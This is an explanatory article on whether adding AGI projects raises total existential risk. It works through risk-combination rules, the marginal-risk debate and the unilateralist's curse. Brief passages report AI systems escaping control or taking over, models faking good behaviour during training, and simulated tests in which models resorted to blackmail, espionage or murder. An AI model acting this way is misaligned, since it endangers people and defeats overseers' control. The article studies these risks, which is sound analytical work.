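# Competing AGI projects and how each additional project changes total existential risk

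## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do almost any intellectual task a person can, without human direction. Several companies are openly trying to build it. Some researchers fear that such a system could escape its makers' control and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Since any of these projects might cause such a catastrophe, the total risk may depend on how many there are as well as on how each is run. The question is how that risk changes when another organisation starts trying to build AGI, including one whose founders want to make AGI safe.

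The number of projects, N, depends on what counts as a project. A short list of American companies at the frontier has five (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). Including Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, or any secret state programme, would raise the number.

### The N+1 argument

An early version of the argument appears in the comments under Mitchell Porter's post *How to get that Friendly Singularity* on LessWrong, a forum whose members discussed the dangers of AGI. The archive on GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer for the forum, dates the post to 10 October 2009. Porter was trying to reconstruct the strategy of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who hoped that researchers would build a "Friendly" AI, one with humane goals, before anyone built an unfriendly one. Porter reasoned that when intelligences with different values come into conflict, the higher intelligence wins.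 Human values therefore have their best chance if the system that grows into a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) holds them from the start. People who accept this argument have a reason to build a superintelligence with better values, even if they fear the technology.

One commenter objected that a system that is general-purpose, needs no humans and can improve itself indefinitely has the same features that its builders suspect are dangerous. It might behave well through many rounds of self-improvement and then become unfriendly in a later one.

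A second commenter answered with some probability. Suppose, following Yudkowsky, that an AGI built without special attention to Friendliness is almost certain to end in disaster. If the careful group stays out, the chance of disaster is then roughly the chance that somebody else builds AGI. If the careful group builds and deploys a system it believes to be Friendly, the chance of disaster is the chance that the group was mistaken. So the careful attempt is the more dangerous option only if

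P(failure | Friendly AI deployed) > P(someone else builds AGI | no Friendly AI).

Suppose there is a 70% chance that someone else will build a dangerous system. The careful group could then have a 60% chance of failing and still improve the odds by going ahead. But this comparison starts after the careful group has built its system and switched it on. It leaves out the possibility that the group joins the race, loses, and gives the others a reason to hurry, or that it wins and somebody else finishes a dangerous system a year later.

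The first commenter's next message brought the other projects back into the argument. Suppose there are N projects in the world that might each "almost-succeed", which makes each one an existential risk. A group that sets out to build a powerful general system raises the number to N+1. Its project adds to the danger, and the group's "best intentions might not outweigh that increase".

The second commenter accepted the arithmetic but said that it obscured how the newcomer's effects change with N. As N grows, the newcomer's effective contribution to the risk shrinks, while its contribution to safer outcomes stays constant, or may even grow if its work has a good effect on whichever project eventually wins.

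One of the reply's two claims is that each additional project contributes less to the risk. A newcomer's share of the danger does fall, since a second project makes up half of the field and a tenth makes up a tenth of it, but the amount of risk it adds may not. A tenth factory on a river may be responsible for only a tenth of the pollution and still put as much into the water as the first one did. Whether AGI projects resemble the factories depends on the combination rule, the assumption about how the risks of single projects combine into a total. If the existing projects have already made disaster nearly certain, a newcomer can add little risk. If each project carries a small and separate risk, a newcomer adds close to its full risk whether it comes second or tenth.

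The claim about safety depends on whether safety knowledge spreads between projects. If a newcomer keeps its safety work to itself, that work helps only if the newcomer wins, which presumably becomes less likely as the field gets more crowded. Shared work can help whichever project wins, so a larger field need not reduce its value. The reply is therefore most convincing when the newcomer publishes its safety methods and rivals are willing to use them, and much weaker when it guards them as trade secrets.

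### Building the system or building tools

If the benefit comes from helping someone else's project, the helper may not need to run an AGI project at all. In the same message, the first commenter had distinguished "singleton strategies" from "safety strategies". Singleton strategies aim at fast, general-purpose power. (On the forum, a singleton is a single agent with effective control of the world.) Safety strategies create deliberately limited things, such as human teams, combinations of people and software, and special-purpose programs. They lower the risk directly, for example by giving AGI projects tools that make them less likely to go wrong, and indirectly, because the people who follow them don't start another AGI project. The commenter's example of a limited but capable entity was LessWrong itself, which as a whole had broader knowledge than any single member and posed almost no threat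 to anyone.

The second commenter thought this was irrelevant. They argued that the two strategies are independent, so each should be judged on its own merits, and that the choice under discussion was whether to attempt a singleton. That is logically correct, but it is less helpful to a founder or donor, who has a limited number of good researchers and can't assign the same person to both. They should compare a new AGI project with the best other use of the same people and money, which might be toolmaking.

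One participant in the thread also seriously doubted that any software short of AGI could answer the questions that mattered, which lie somewhere between physics, philosophy and human psychology. The same participant distrusted enhanced human teams because their members would be enormously tempted to use their new power to acquire more. According to another comment, an AGI automates the whole decision-making cycle, while a tool improves part of it and leaves people in charge of the rest. This is a usable test for telling the two apart, but it doesn't cover a tool's effect on the speed of AGI development. A tool that makes an AGI project safer may also make it faster, so toolmakers who never add to N can still affect how soon the danger arrives.

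### What counts as a catastrophe, and what it means to nearly succeed

"Existential risk" is broader than "extinction risk", but people often treat the two as the same. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to this in a forum comment. He wrote that an existential catastrophe does not require human extinction, so an existential risk of 20 percentage points does not imply an 80% chance of survival. For example, everyone might survive under the permanent rule of a system that disregards what they want. He added that extinction may not always be an existential catastrophe either, depending on how one defines "humanity". Someone who counts non-biological descendants as part of humanity might not see the end of the biological species as one. Two people who give the same percentage for the risk from AGI may therefore be estimating different events.

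The commenter's "almost-succeed" here means building a system that is powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe but that the project cannot control. A project whose system never becomes very capable does not pose this risk. Porter's post explains how a project can succeed only in part. In the type of agent he discussed, one part of the design specifies the goal and another, independent part works out how to achieve it. The problem-solving part will pursue any goal it can parse, however absurd, much as a calculator evaluates whatever someone types into it. A team can thus get the problem-solving right and the goal wrong, and the better the problem-solver, the worse the consequences. Modern AI systems are not divided this cleanly, but the argument requires only that a team can make a system capable without being able to control it.

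Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was very pessimistic about a careful team's chances in remarks reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*. He imagined that the Singularity Institute, the organisation around Yudkowsky, had an argument for the safety of its design, that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument, and that the institute then switched the system on. He put the probability of an outcome essentially as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI above 90%. He also said that he had no tight argument for the figure, so it is best read as a report of one informed person's distrust. The 2009 comparison depends heavily on this failure rate. If it is above 90%, the careful attempt is the worse choice unless it is at least 90% certain that someone else will build AGI anyway. If it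 is 20%, the attempt looks good even if the rivals are quite likely to fail to build AGI.

### Total risk, marginal risk and the reactions of others

Total risk is the probability that some project causes an existential catastrophe, all projects taken together. Marginal risk is the change in total risk when one project is added or removed. Writing R(N) for the total risk with N projects, the marginal risk of a newcomer is

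R(N+1) − R(N),

where both terms describe the world after everybody has adjusted. That last condition does most of the work. Imagine nine projects with a total risk of 20%, and a tenth that joins them. Its own system adds 2 percentage points. Two of the older projects shorten their testing to stay ahead of it, which adds another 3. Its published safety research takes 1 off. Total risk is now 24%, and the marginal risk is 4 points, twice what an inspection of the newcomer alone would have suggested. (The figures are invented.) With other reactions the sum could come out negative, and then the additional project would have made the world safer.

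Theorists mostly work out such reactions using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each party, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. For example, if the front rows stand up at a seated concert, everyone behind them has to stand to see, and soon the whole audience is standing. This is stable because anyone who sat down alone would lose their view, but nearly everyone is worse off than if they had all stayed seated. An equilibrium is therefore a prediction of what people will end up doing, even if the outcome is bad for them. In a model of an AGI race, the choice is usually how much safety to give up for speed, and the modeller adds a project to see how the equilibrium changes.

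An externality is a harm or benefit of someone's action that falls on other people, and that the person acting has no selfish reason to consider. Someone who speeds down a residential street gets home two minutes earlier, while most of the danger falls on the children playing there. The driver could be hurt in a crash too, and so slows down a little, but less than the neighbours would like. Similarly, AGI developers would not escape a catastrophe they caused, but they are a tiny part of what it would destroy. A developer can weigh its own interests sensibly and still take more risk than the rest of the world would accept.

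### Three questions that are easy to run together

The question of whether more projects mean more risk can be about the number of chances of disaster. Even if everything else stays fixed, and no project speeds up or slows down in response to the new one, there is still one more team that might nearly succeed. The original N+1 argument is about this additional chance and doesn't assume that projects race.

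An additional project can also affect risk by changing how careful each project is. A newcomer may frighten existing teams into cutting corners, but it may equally discourage them or show them a safety method worth copying. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether another team would make projects more or less careful.

The question can also be about how soon AGI arrives. A new project brings money and talented people into the field and may bring the date forward, even if every team is as careful as before. Whether an earlier date is bad is disputed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay would give more time to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. But delay would also leave humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, especially synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, without a superintelligence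 that could reduce them. Delay tends to lower the overall danger if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low. The paper's "total existential risk" covers every source of catastrophe, including engineered pandemics, so it is broader than the total risk from AGI projects, and a new project that hastened AGI could raise one while lowering the other.

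The three answers can conflict over a single decision. Suppose two laboratories merge. There is one fewer team that might nearly succeed, and neither laboratory has to fear being beaten by the other. But the merged laboratory has the computing power and research staff of both, so it may well finish earlier than either would have alone. Someone who cares mostly about the number of chances will welcome the merger, while someone who thinks alignment research needs another ten years may oppose it, even if they agree on all the facts.

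## How the risks of separate projects combine

Even if a new AGI project changes nobody's behaviour, how much it adds to total risk depends on the rule for combining the projects' risks, and four simple rules give very different results.

Here, p is the probability that a single project, taken alone, causes an existential catastrophe. p accounts for both the chance that the project builds a powerful enough system and the chance that it then fails to control the system.

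### Independent chances

If the fate of one project has no bearing on the fate of another, the world gets through only if every project avoids disaster. With N equally risky projects the probability of that is (1 − p)^N, so total risk is

R(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

and the next project adds p(1 − p)^N.

If each project independently has a 10% risk of causing an existential disaster, total risk is 10% for one project, 19% for two, 27% for three and 41% for five. The second project adds 9 percentage points and a sixth would add about 6. Each additional project adds less because a disaster it causes changes the outcome only if no other project causes one. More generally, a new project with a risk of q adds q × (1 − R), where R is the total risk from all the others. A new project with a 10% risk therefore adds 9.5 points if R is 5%, and only 1 point if R is 90%.

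When each project's risk is small, the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, where a second such model could double the probability (to 1.99% if the risks are independent). They also warn that several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, making them harder to control together than any one alone. The formula would then underestimate the total risk, because no single project's p would include the danger created by the combination.

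### A shared flaw

AGI projects may all rely on the same methods, in which case they all fail if those methods contain a hidden flaw, and none fails otherwise. Total risk then stays at p however many projects there are.

If half of each project's 10% risk comes from a flaw that all projects share and half from its own mistakes, five projects have a total risk of 27.5%. The total would be 41% if their failures were independent and 10% if they always failed together.

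There are economic reasons to expect competing projects to use many of the same methods. A failed training run for a frontier model is very expensive, so companies trying to catch up have a motive to copy methods that have already worked. Laboratories also use their existing systems to help build new ones, which may inherit the old systems' flaws. However, some alignment researchers think that a system's goals depend heavily on the later stages of training, where developers use different data for different purposes. If so, two companies could use the same algorithm without having the same failures.

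*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, such as a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour. Three techniques that are easy to use with current models share almost all of their weaknesses: training a model on human ratings of its answers, training it on ratings from an AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Techniques with fewer of these weaknesses, such as building an AI that explains and predicts but does not act, would probably reduce performance more. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it suggests that competing companies have a reason to choose the same vulnerable methods.

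Correlation between failures increases the risk when a system relies on several safeguards. Suppose a system has ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is 10%. Correlation is dangerous here because any one working safeguard would prevent the disaster. With separate projects, one failure may be enough to cause a disaster, so correlation lowers the total risk for a given risk per project.

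But common methods can also increase p, the risk from each project. Suppose five projects each rely on two safeguards, and each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing. If all the failures are independent, each project has a 1% risk and the total is about 5%. If all the safeguards in all the projects fail together, each project's risk and the total are both 10%. A sixth project would then add no risk, even though the total is twice as high as in the independent case. So if another project wouldn't increase the total risk, that isn't evidence that the total is low.

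Existing models do make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

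Neither result gives the probability that a second AGI project will fail if the first one does. The 60% figure concerns which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, and a poor forecast is very different from a loss of control. Results from tests of harmful conduct are more mixed. *From 8B to Frontier* put 22 models from nine developers in simulated situations where they could resort to blackmail, espionage or murder. It reported harmful conduct in 0–1% of cases for the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models it covered, under every instruction tried, and in 100% of cases for DeepSeek V3.2 in the murder scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) likewise found some misbehaviour across several developers' models and some almost entirely in one. Present-day failures are therefore partly shared, which favours something between the independent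 rule and the shared flaw. It is much harder to say whether the flaws that matter most in an AGI would be among the shared ones.

### The first success

Perhaps only the first project to build AGI matters, because its system determines what happens to all the others. Total risk is then the winner's risk. If one project is certain to win, this equals the average of the projects' failure rates, weighted by each one's chance of finishing first. Five projects that each have a 10% failure rate therefore carry the same 10% total risk as one. Adding a more careful project can lower the total by displacement, which means finishing first in place of a riskier one.

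If the first AGI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, later projects make no difference. The rule is doubtful when the first AGI is safe, because that system, or the people who control it, must then protect the world from every later failure. Some people expect this to happen almost automatically, because they think the first AGI would quickly improve itself into a superintelligence and could block its rivals.

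*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum essay, doubts that the first controlled AGI would stop other projects if AI improves more slowly. Without a miraculous weapon, it would have to sabotage them by hacking their software and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. The attempt might fail or escalate into a nuclear war, and the people in charge of the AGI may lack the nerve to try.

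Replies to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* disputed how much this matters. One commenter expected slow progress to produce many similarly capable AIs, so that no single action by the first would be decisive. Another doubted that attackers have such a large advantage over defenders, although they thought biotechnology came closest to giving them one. If defence is easy enough, a group of safe AIs might contain a dangerous one without forbidding anyone to build it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* concluded that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, and that an existential threat might therefore persist even after researchers solve technical alignment.

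The total risk from several projects depends on what a 50% chance of protection means. Suppose five projects finish one after another, each with a 10% risk. If each safe success independently has a 50% chance of making the world permanently secure, the total risk is about 18%. It stays below 18.2% however many projects follow, because an earlier success will probably have secured the world before they finish. But the 50% may instead express doubt about whether a safe success can secure the world at all. In that case, the total risk is 10% if the first success protects everyone and 41% if no success can, which averages to about 25%. People who agree that protection is "50% likely" may therefore still disagree about how much risk a fifth project adds.

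### The least careful project

Suppose AGI projects all face one technical problem of unknown difficulty and differ only in how much care they take. Whenever a careful project would fail, a less careful one would fail too, so total risk equals the risk of the least careful project. A new project raises it only by being less careful than all the existing ones. Similarly, if houses along a river have flood walls of different heights, the chance that at least one house floods depends on the lowest wall, and adding houses with walls at least that high doesn't change it. If all the projects are equally careful, this is the same as the case of a shared flaw.

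Misuse can produce the same pattern. Someone who wants an AI to help design a biological weapon needs only one model that will do it, so stronger safeguards on other models may achieve little. According to Williams and colleagues, this reasoning holds only if the attacker knows about the weakly guarded model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using two models together. They consider the last condition unlikely, since models have different strengths. They are even more sceptical about applying the reasoning to systems that escape control, where each risky system can start its own disaster.

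The table compares the rules, assuming that every project would finish and that each is equally likely to be first. One column has five equally careful projects, and the other has four of these and a careless newcomer.

| Combination rule | Five projects at 10% | Four at 10%, one at 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent chances | 41% | 48% |
| A shared flaw | 10% | Not possible |
| The first success | 10% | 12% |
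| The least careful project | 10% | 20% |

If all projects are equally risky, adding another raises the total risk only when each can independently cause a catastrophe. A newcomer more careless than the existing projects raises the total in that case, and also when only the project that wins the race can cause a catastrophe. The increase is much smaller in the second case because the newcomer has to win before it can do any damage. This comparison doesn't apply to projects that always fail together, since they cannot have different risks.

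### The dispute over marginal risk

AI companies already use a version of marginal reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes companies' safety frameworks as especially valuable when a model creates "heightened marginal risk", meaning that it is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at that time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's policy had a similar provision but required its safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's. This calculation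 is narrower than a full assessment of marginal risk because it can leave out how rivals would respond.

In 2026 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter *The Real AI*, attacked this way of thinking in a post called "Marginal risk is BS". He asked readers to imagine a laboratory that modifies viruses so carelessly that each month it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic. Another laboratory being equally careless would not make the first one's work acceptable, he argued, because "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering everyone's life. He also thought that reasoning this way made developers less likely to cooperate, when they ought to be agreeing that nobody will build systems with unacceptable risks.

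The example depends on how the risks combine, although the moral point does not. Two independent laboratories, each with a 1% monthly risk of starting a pandemic, have a 21% chance of starting one within a year, compared with 11% for one laboratory. The second laboratory adds about 10 points, so even someone who cared only about marginal risk should want to close it. Marginal reasoning excuses a project when the disaster would probably happen without it. Williams and colleagues give a better example of this, in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two would cause a fatal disease. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

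Krueger also had practical objections. He estimated that with three to ten frontier developers, depending on who counts as one, a single developer's marginal risk should naively be three to ten times smaller than the total. That reduction would not make an unacceptable chance of extinction acceptable. A company could also make every increase look small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, total risk rises by about 10%, even though each considers its own increase tolerable.

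A commenter replied that the marginal risk could be far smaller than a third of the total, even with three developers. In the commenter's example, each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned it by then. Each is about equally likely to get there first, and the first system decides the fate of the world, because an aligned one would prevent later disasters. Total risk is the chance that somebody gets there multiplied by the 90% chance that the winner has failed to align its system:

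R(N) = (1 − 0.2^N) × 0.9.

The total existential risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds only 2.88 points, much less than a third of the total.

The first developer adds most of the risk because it raises the chance of a superintelligence from zero to 80%. A second matters only in the 20% of cases where the first doesn't build one, and a third only in the 4% where neither of the others does. The total can never exceed 90%, the failure rate of whoever wins. But which developer counts as the first is arbitrary. If any one of them stopped, the risk from the other two would still be 86.4%. The three marginal risks add up to 8.64 percentage points, while stopping all three would remove 89.28. Each developer can be right that its own effect is small even though the three are together responsible for nearly all of the danger, which is a strong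 reason to decide about them jointly.

Krueger accepted that his estimate was too naive and added a footnote, where he wrote that disasters may be overdetermined, since a second rogue AI makes no difference if the first has already killed everyone, and that the developers' risks are correlated because their technology is similar. Both make one developer's marginal risk smaller than he estimated. He added that more developers mean stronger competition, which might encourage them to take more risks and so make the marginal risk larger.

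He also said that his naive calculation was more accurate when the risk was smaller. That is correct for independent chances, but under the commenter's rule it depends on why the risk is small. The number of developers matters most when it is doubtful that any of them will reach a deadly level. Suppose each developer still has an 80% chance of reaching that level, but now has a 99% chance of having aligned its system. Three developers have a total risk of just under 1%, and the third still contributes only about 3% of it. If instead alignment remains unlikely and each developer has just a 10% chance of reaching a deadly level, the third contributes about 30% of the total, close to Krueger's estimate.

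The commenter called the example oversimplified and said it mainly left out the possibility of coordination and the greater chance that somebody will break an agreement as more parties join. Krueger added that a developer who believed the risk was that high would probably not want to start even if it were the only one. The developers would then be in a stag hunt, a game in which everyone prefers to cooperate if the others do, and they would mainly need assurance that the others would cooperate. Assurance would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain from going ahead whatever the others did.

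Another participant objected that founders of AGI companies don't usually defend themselves by saying they add little risk, because they believe they improve the odds of a good outcome. Krueger replied that he was criticizing the institutional use of "marginal risk", not individuals' reasons for their work. The exchange therefore leaves the careful newcomer's case mostly unanswered, since that case depends on the newcomer reducing total risk.

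### Draws from an urn

The independent rule came up again in a debate about whether the West should have a single AGI project. One participant compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems, where each additional project means another draw. If each draw carries, say, a 5% risk of misalignment, the world should draw as few times as possible, even if no project rushed.

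The argument depends on a misaligned AGI doing more harm than an aligned one can undo. The participant thought it would, because people are fragile and easy to threaten, and because terrorists and assassins often succeed against well-defended societies. If one project produced an aligned AGI and another produced a misaligned one three months later, the early success would not help much. The participant preferred a controlled process that inspects every system and uses the aligned ones for alignment research, so that the next system is less likely to be misaligned.

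An opponent answered that a single responsible laboratory could change how everyone else behaves, either by discovering a scalable method of alignment or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous systems. The opponent preferred having five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to having one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

Suppose each of five independent projects has a 60% chance of producing a misaligned system. Total risk is about 99% (1 − 0.4^5) if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but about 8% (0.6^5) if one aligned system is enough to prevent it. If a shared flaw means that the projects all succeed or fail together, total risk is 60%, the same as for a single project, so adding projects neither raises nor lowers it.

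The first participant doubted that companies would share valuable alignment methods with rivals, and a project that succeeds at alignment but keeps its methods secret has to protect the world by itself. The opponent thought that a single success could help for now, but that this might reverse once AIs could design world-ending weapons. In a later message, the opponent still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

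Counting projects can also be misleading because each draw from the urn represents a system, and one project may build many systems. If the risks are independent, ten projects that each build one dangerous system take as many chances as one project that builds ten. Closing nine of the ten projects would not help if the remaining one built all the systems the others had planned.

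## When each project decides alone that its system is safe

So far, we have treated p as fixed for each project. But before a project can cause a catastrophe, its leaders usually have to decide that a system is safe enough to train or release, and they may be wrong. If several projects face the same decision and any of them can go ahead without the others, the outcome depends on the most optimistic one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the group will then act too often, even if every member wants only what is best for the world.

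"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives an example in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost 1°. This can happen even if no country is selfish or competing with the others. In a real case from 1859, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

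The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the item's value.

### The arithmetic

Let V be the true value to the world of releasing a certain kind of AI system, so that V is negative if release does more harm than good. Each project estimates V with some random error and releases the system if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, one project wrongly releases a harmful system with probability

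p = 1 − F(−V),

and at least one of N projects does so with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N.

This is the formula for independent chances again, except that p is now the probability of mistaking a harmful release for a beneficial one.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A project then releases the system only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a probability of 16%. The table shows the probability that at least one project releases the system for different correlations between the projects' errors.

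| Projects | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 32% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

If projects make independent errors, at least one of ten is much more likely to release the system than a single project of the same competence. The average of the ten estimates is more reliable than a single estimate, but the highest one determines whether the system is released, and it tends to get worse as the number of projects grows. General caution only raises the number of projects at which a mistaken release becomes likely. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas proved that the probability of a mistaken release approaches 100% as the number of projects grows, unless there is a limit on how wrong an estimate can be.

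These percentages are not the total risk. A 2% chance of disaster can be enough to give a release negative value, but the world would probably survive that release.

The size of the errors matters as much as the number of projects. If better testing halved the standard deviation to 0.5, five projects would have an 11% chance of a mistaken release, lower than the 16% for a single project with the original errors. If the standard deviation were 2, the chance for five projects would be 84%. The curse is worst for systems whose danger is hard to judge. A system with a true value of −5 would be obviously harmful. With the original errors, the chance that any of ten projects would release it is about 3 in a million, though this would approach 100% with enough projects.

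Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares language models' estimates of that risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question was about AI as a whole, so this spread doesn't measure how wrong a project might be about its own system. But it makes it plausible that several well-informed teams could look at similar evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

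The language models' answers averaged about 10% and varied about a fifth as much as the researchers'. Developers who relied on such models to assess their systems might therefore make similar mistakes. As the last section mentioned, three language models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If five projects' judgements were that closely correlated, the chance of a mistaken release in the example would be 32%, compared with 58% if their errors were independent.

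But correlated errors also make a second opinion less useful. If five projects with independent errors acted on the average of their estimates, they would wrongly release the system 1.3% of the time. That rises to 10% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 16% if their errors are identical, the same rate as for one project deciding alone.

In the model, the value of the action doesn't depend on who takes it. This assumption is reasonable for spraying sulphates, but two AGI projects may build systems that differ in safety. The curse applies most directly to decisions whose value is about the same whoever makes them, such as whether to train systems above a certain level of capability or publish a dangerous method. As with the draws from an urn, one company that makes ten such decisions, with an independent error each time, creates the same total risk as ten companies that make one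 each.

### Ways of lifting the curse

The most obvious remedy is for projects to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this can be slow and expensive, that the parties may not know who the others are, and that people often still disagree after a full briefing. Sharing can also be dangerous in itself, as it would be for AGI developers if the best evidence about a system's dangers would also help a rival build such a system.

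A project can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. Its decision to release makes a difference only if no other project would release such a system. In that case the others have presumably all judged the system harmful, which is evidence that the project has made a mistake. It should therefore estimate the value of releasing on the assumption that every other project has decided against it.

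In their example, the true value and the errors each have a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The best policy for two agents is for each to act only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and for four agents the threshold is 1. If four projects applied a threshold of 1 to the harmful system above, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 50% to 9%. But the chance that all four would hold back a beneficial system with a value of +1 would rise from under 0.1% to 6%.

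*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, takes this reasoning further, using a 1998 result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer. Suppose every project released its system whenever its own evidence was favourable. A project that imagined being the only one to release would then conclude that all the others had unfavourable evidence, and would hold back. But if every project held back for this reason, a project could learn nothing about the others' evidence from their inaction, and should trust its own again. There is an equilibrium in which a project with favourable evidence releases its system only some of the time.

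With 15 projects, evidence that is right 75% of the time, and mistakes that are equally bad in both directions, that probability is about 15%. The chance that at least one project releases a harmful system is then about 43%, compared with 99% if they all follow their own evidence. This chance levels off at about 42% as the number of projects grows, so the curse need not make disaster nearly certain. But 42% is still a terrible error rate, and the post recommends a majority vote as far better.

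AGI companies probably could not follow this strategy, because it requires them to have the same goals and to know roughly how many others face the decision and how reliable everyone's evidence is. One commenter pointed out that the analysis also fails if the errors aren't independent. In addition, the leading project may reach a dangerous capability months before anyone else. Its rivals' inaction then shows only that they haven't built the system yet, so the leader has to imagine what they would decide if they had.

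The remaining remedy is to let the group decide, while everyone remains free to disagree. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". A group can follow existing laws, for example, or hold a majority vote. In a vote, five projects with independent errors would wrongly approve the harmful system only 3% of the time. Scientists did something similar in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

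But a vote among the existing projects would leave out some people who could have founded an AGI project and didn't because they thought it too dangerous, so the voters would probably be more optimistic than the experts as a whole. A project may also vote while intending to go ahead whatever the result. National laws can stop such a project, but if each country makes its own rules, the outcome depends on the most optimistic government instead of the most optimistic company.

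### Objections

When any one party can block an action, the curse leads to too little action instead of too much. If a system has a value of +1 and five evaluators with the same independent errors each have a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. Requiring unanimous approval for every release would therefore replace excessive risk with excessive caution. That may be worthwhile if the possible harm is extinction, but it would still block some beneficial systems. The same problem affects an agreement to pause AI development if it needs every developer's consent, because the developer who is most optimistic about AI can then both release a system alone and prevent the others from agreeing to wait.

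A more fundamental objection is that deference would have suppressed some of the best decisions in history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, among others. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from tribal loyalty to the threat of prison, and that another principle favouring conformity would slow progress. According to the post, people who oppose an action should give specific reasons to expect harm.

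Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might have made the past worse. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed, and that the curse may have helped by offsetting excessive respect for authority. Neither point settles how much deference is right today. But most of the examples involve someone resisting an authority or revealing information. One commenter under the post proposed the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," and a person can indeed argue that an AI system is safe, or warn that it isn't, without having the right to release it.

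Society also has ways of coping with individual errors. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for small chances of extreme harm, under-regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions. His argument implies that the curse is stronger when nobody else can stop a dangerous system after its developer has approved it.

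### Who decides in 2026

As of late 2026, for the most part, only the developer can judge whether its system is safe. Outsiders can see what a developer considers dangerous from the thresholds in its published safety framework, but the developer still judges whether its system has crossed them. Agreeing on one threshold wouldn't be enough to remove the unilateralist's curse. In the worked example, every project already has the same threshold, zero, and five projects still have a 58% chance of a mistaken release. Bostrom and colleagues recommend higher thresholds, which would make a developer more cautious as the number of rivals grew. But the clauses described in the last section let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has already gone ahead without equivalent ones, so one optimistic judgement can spread.

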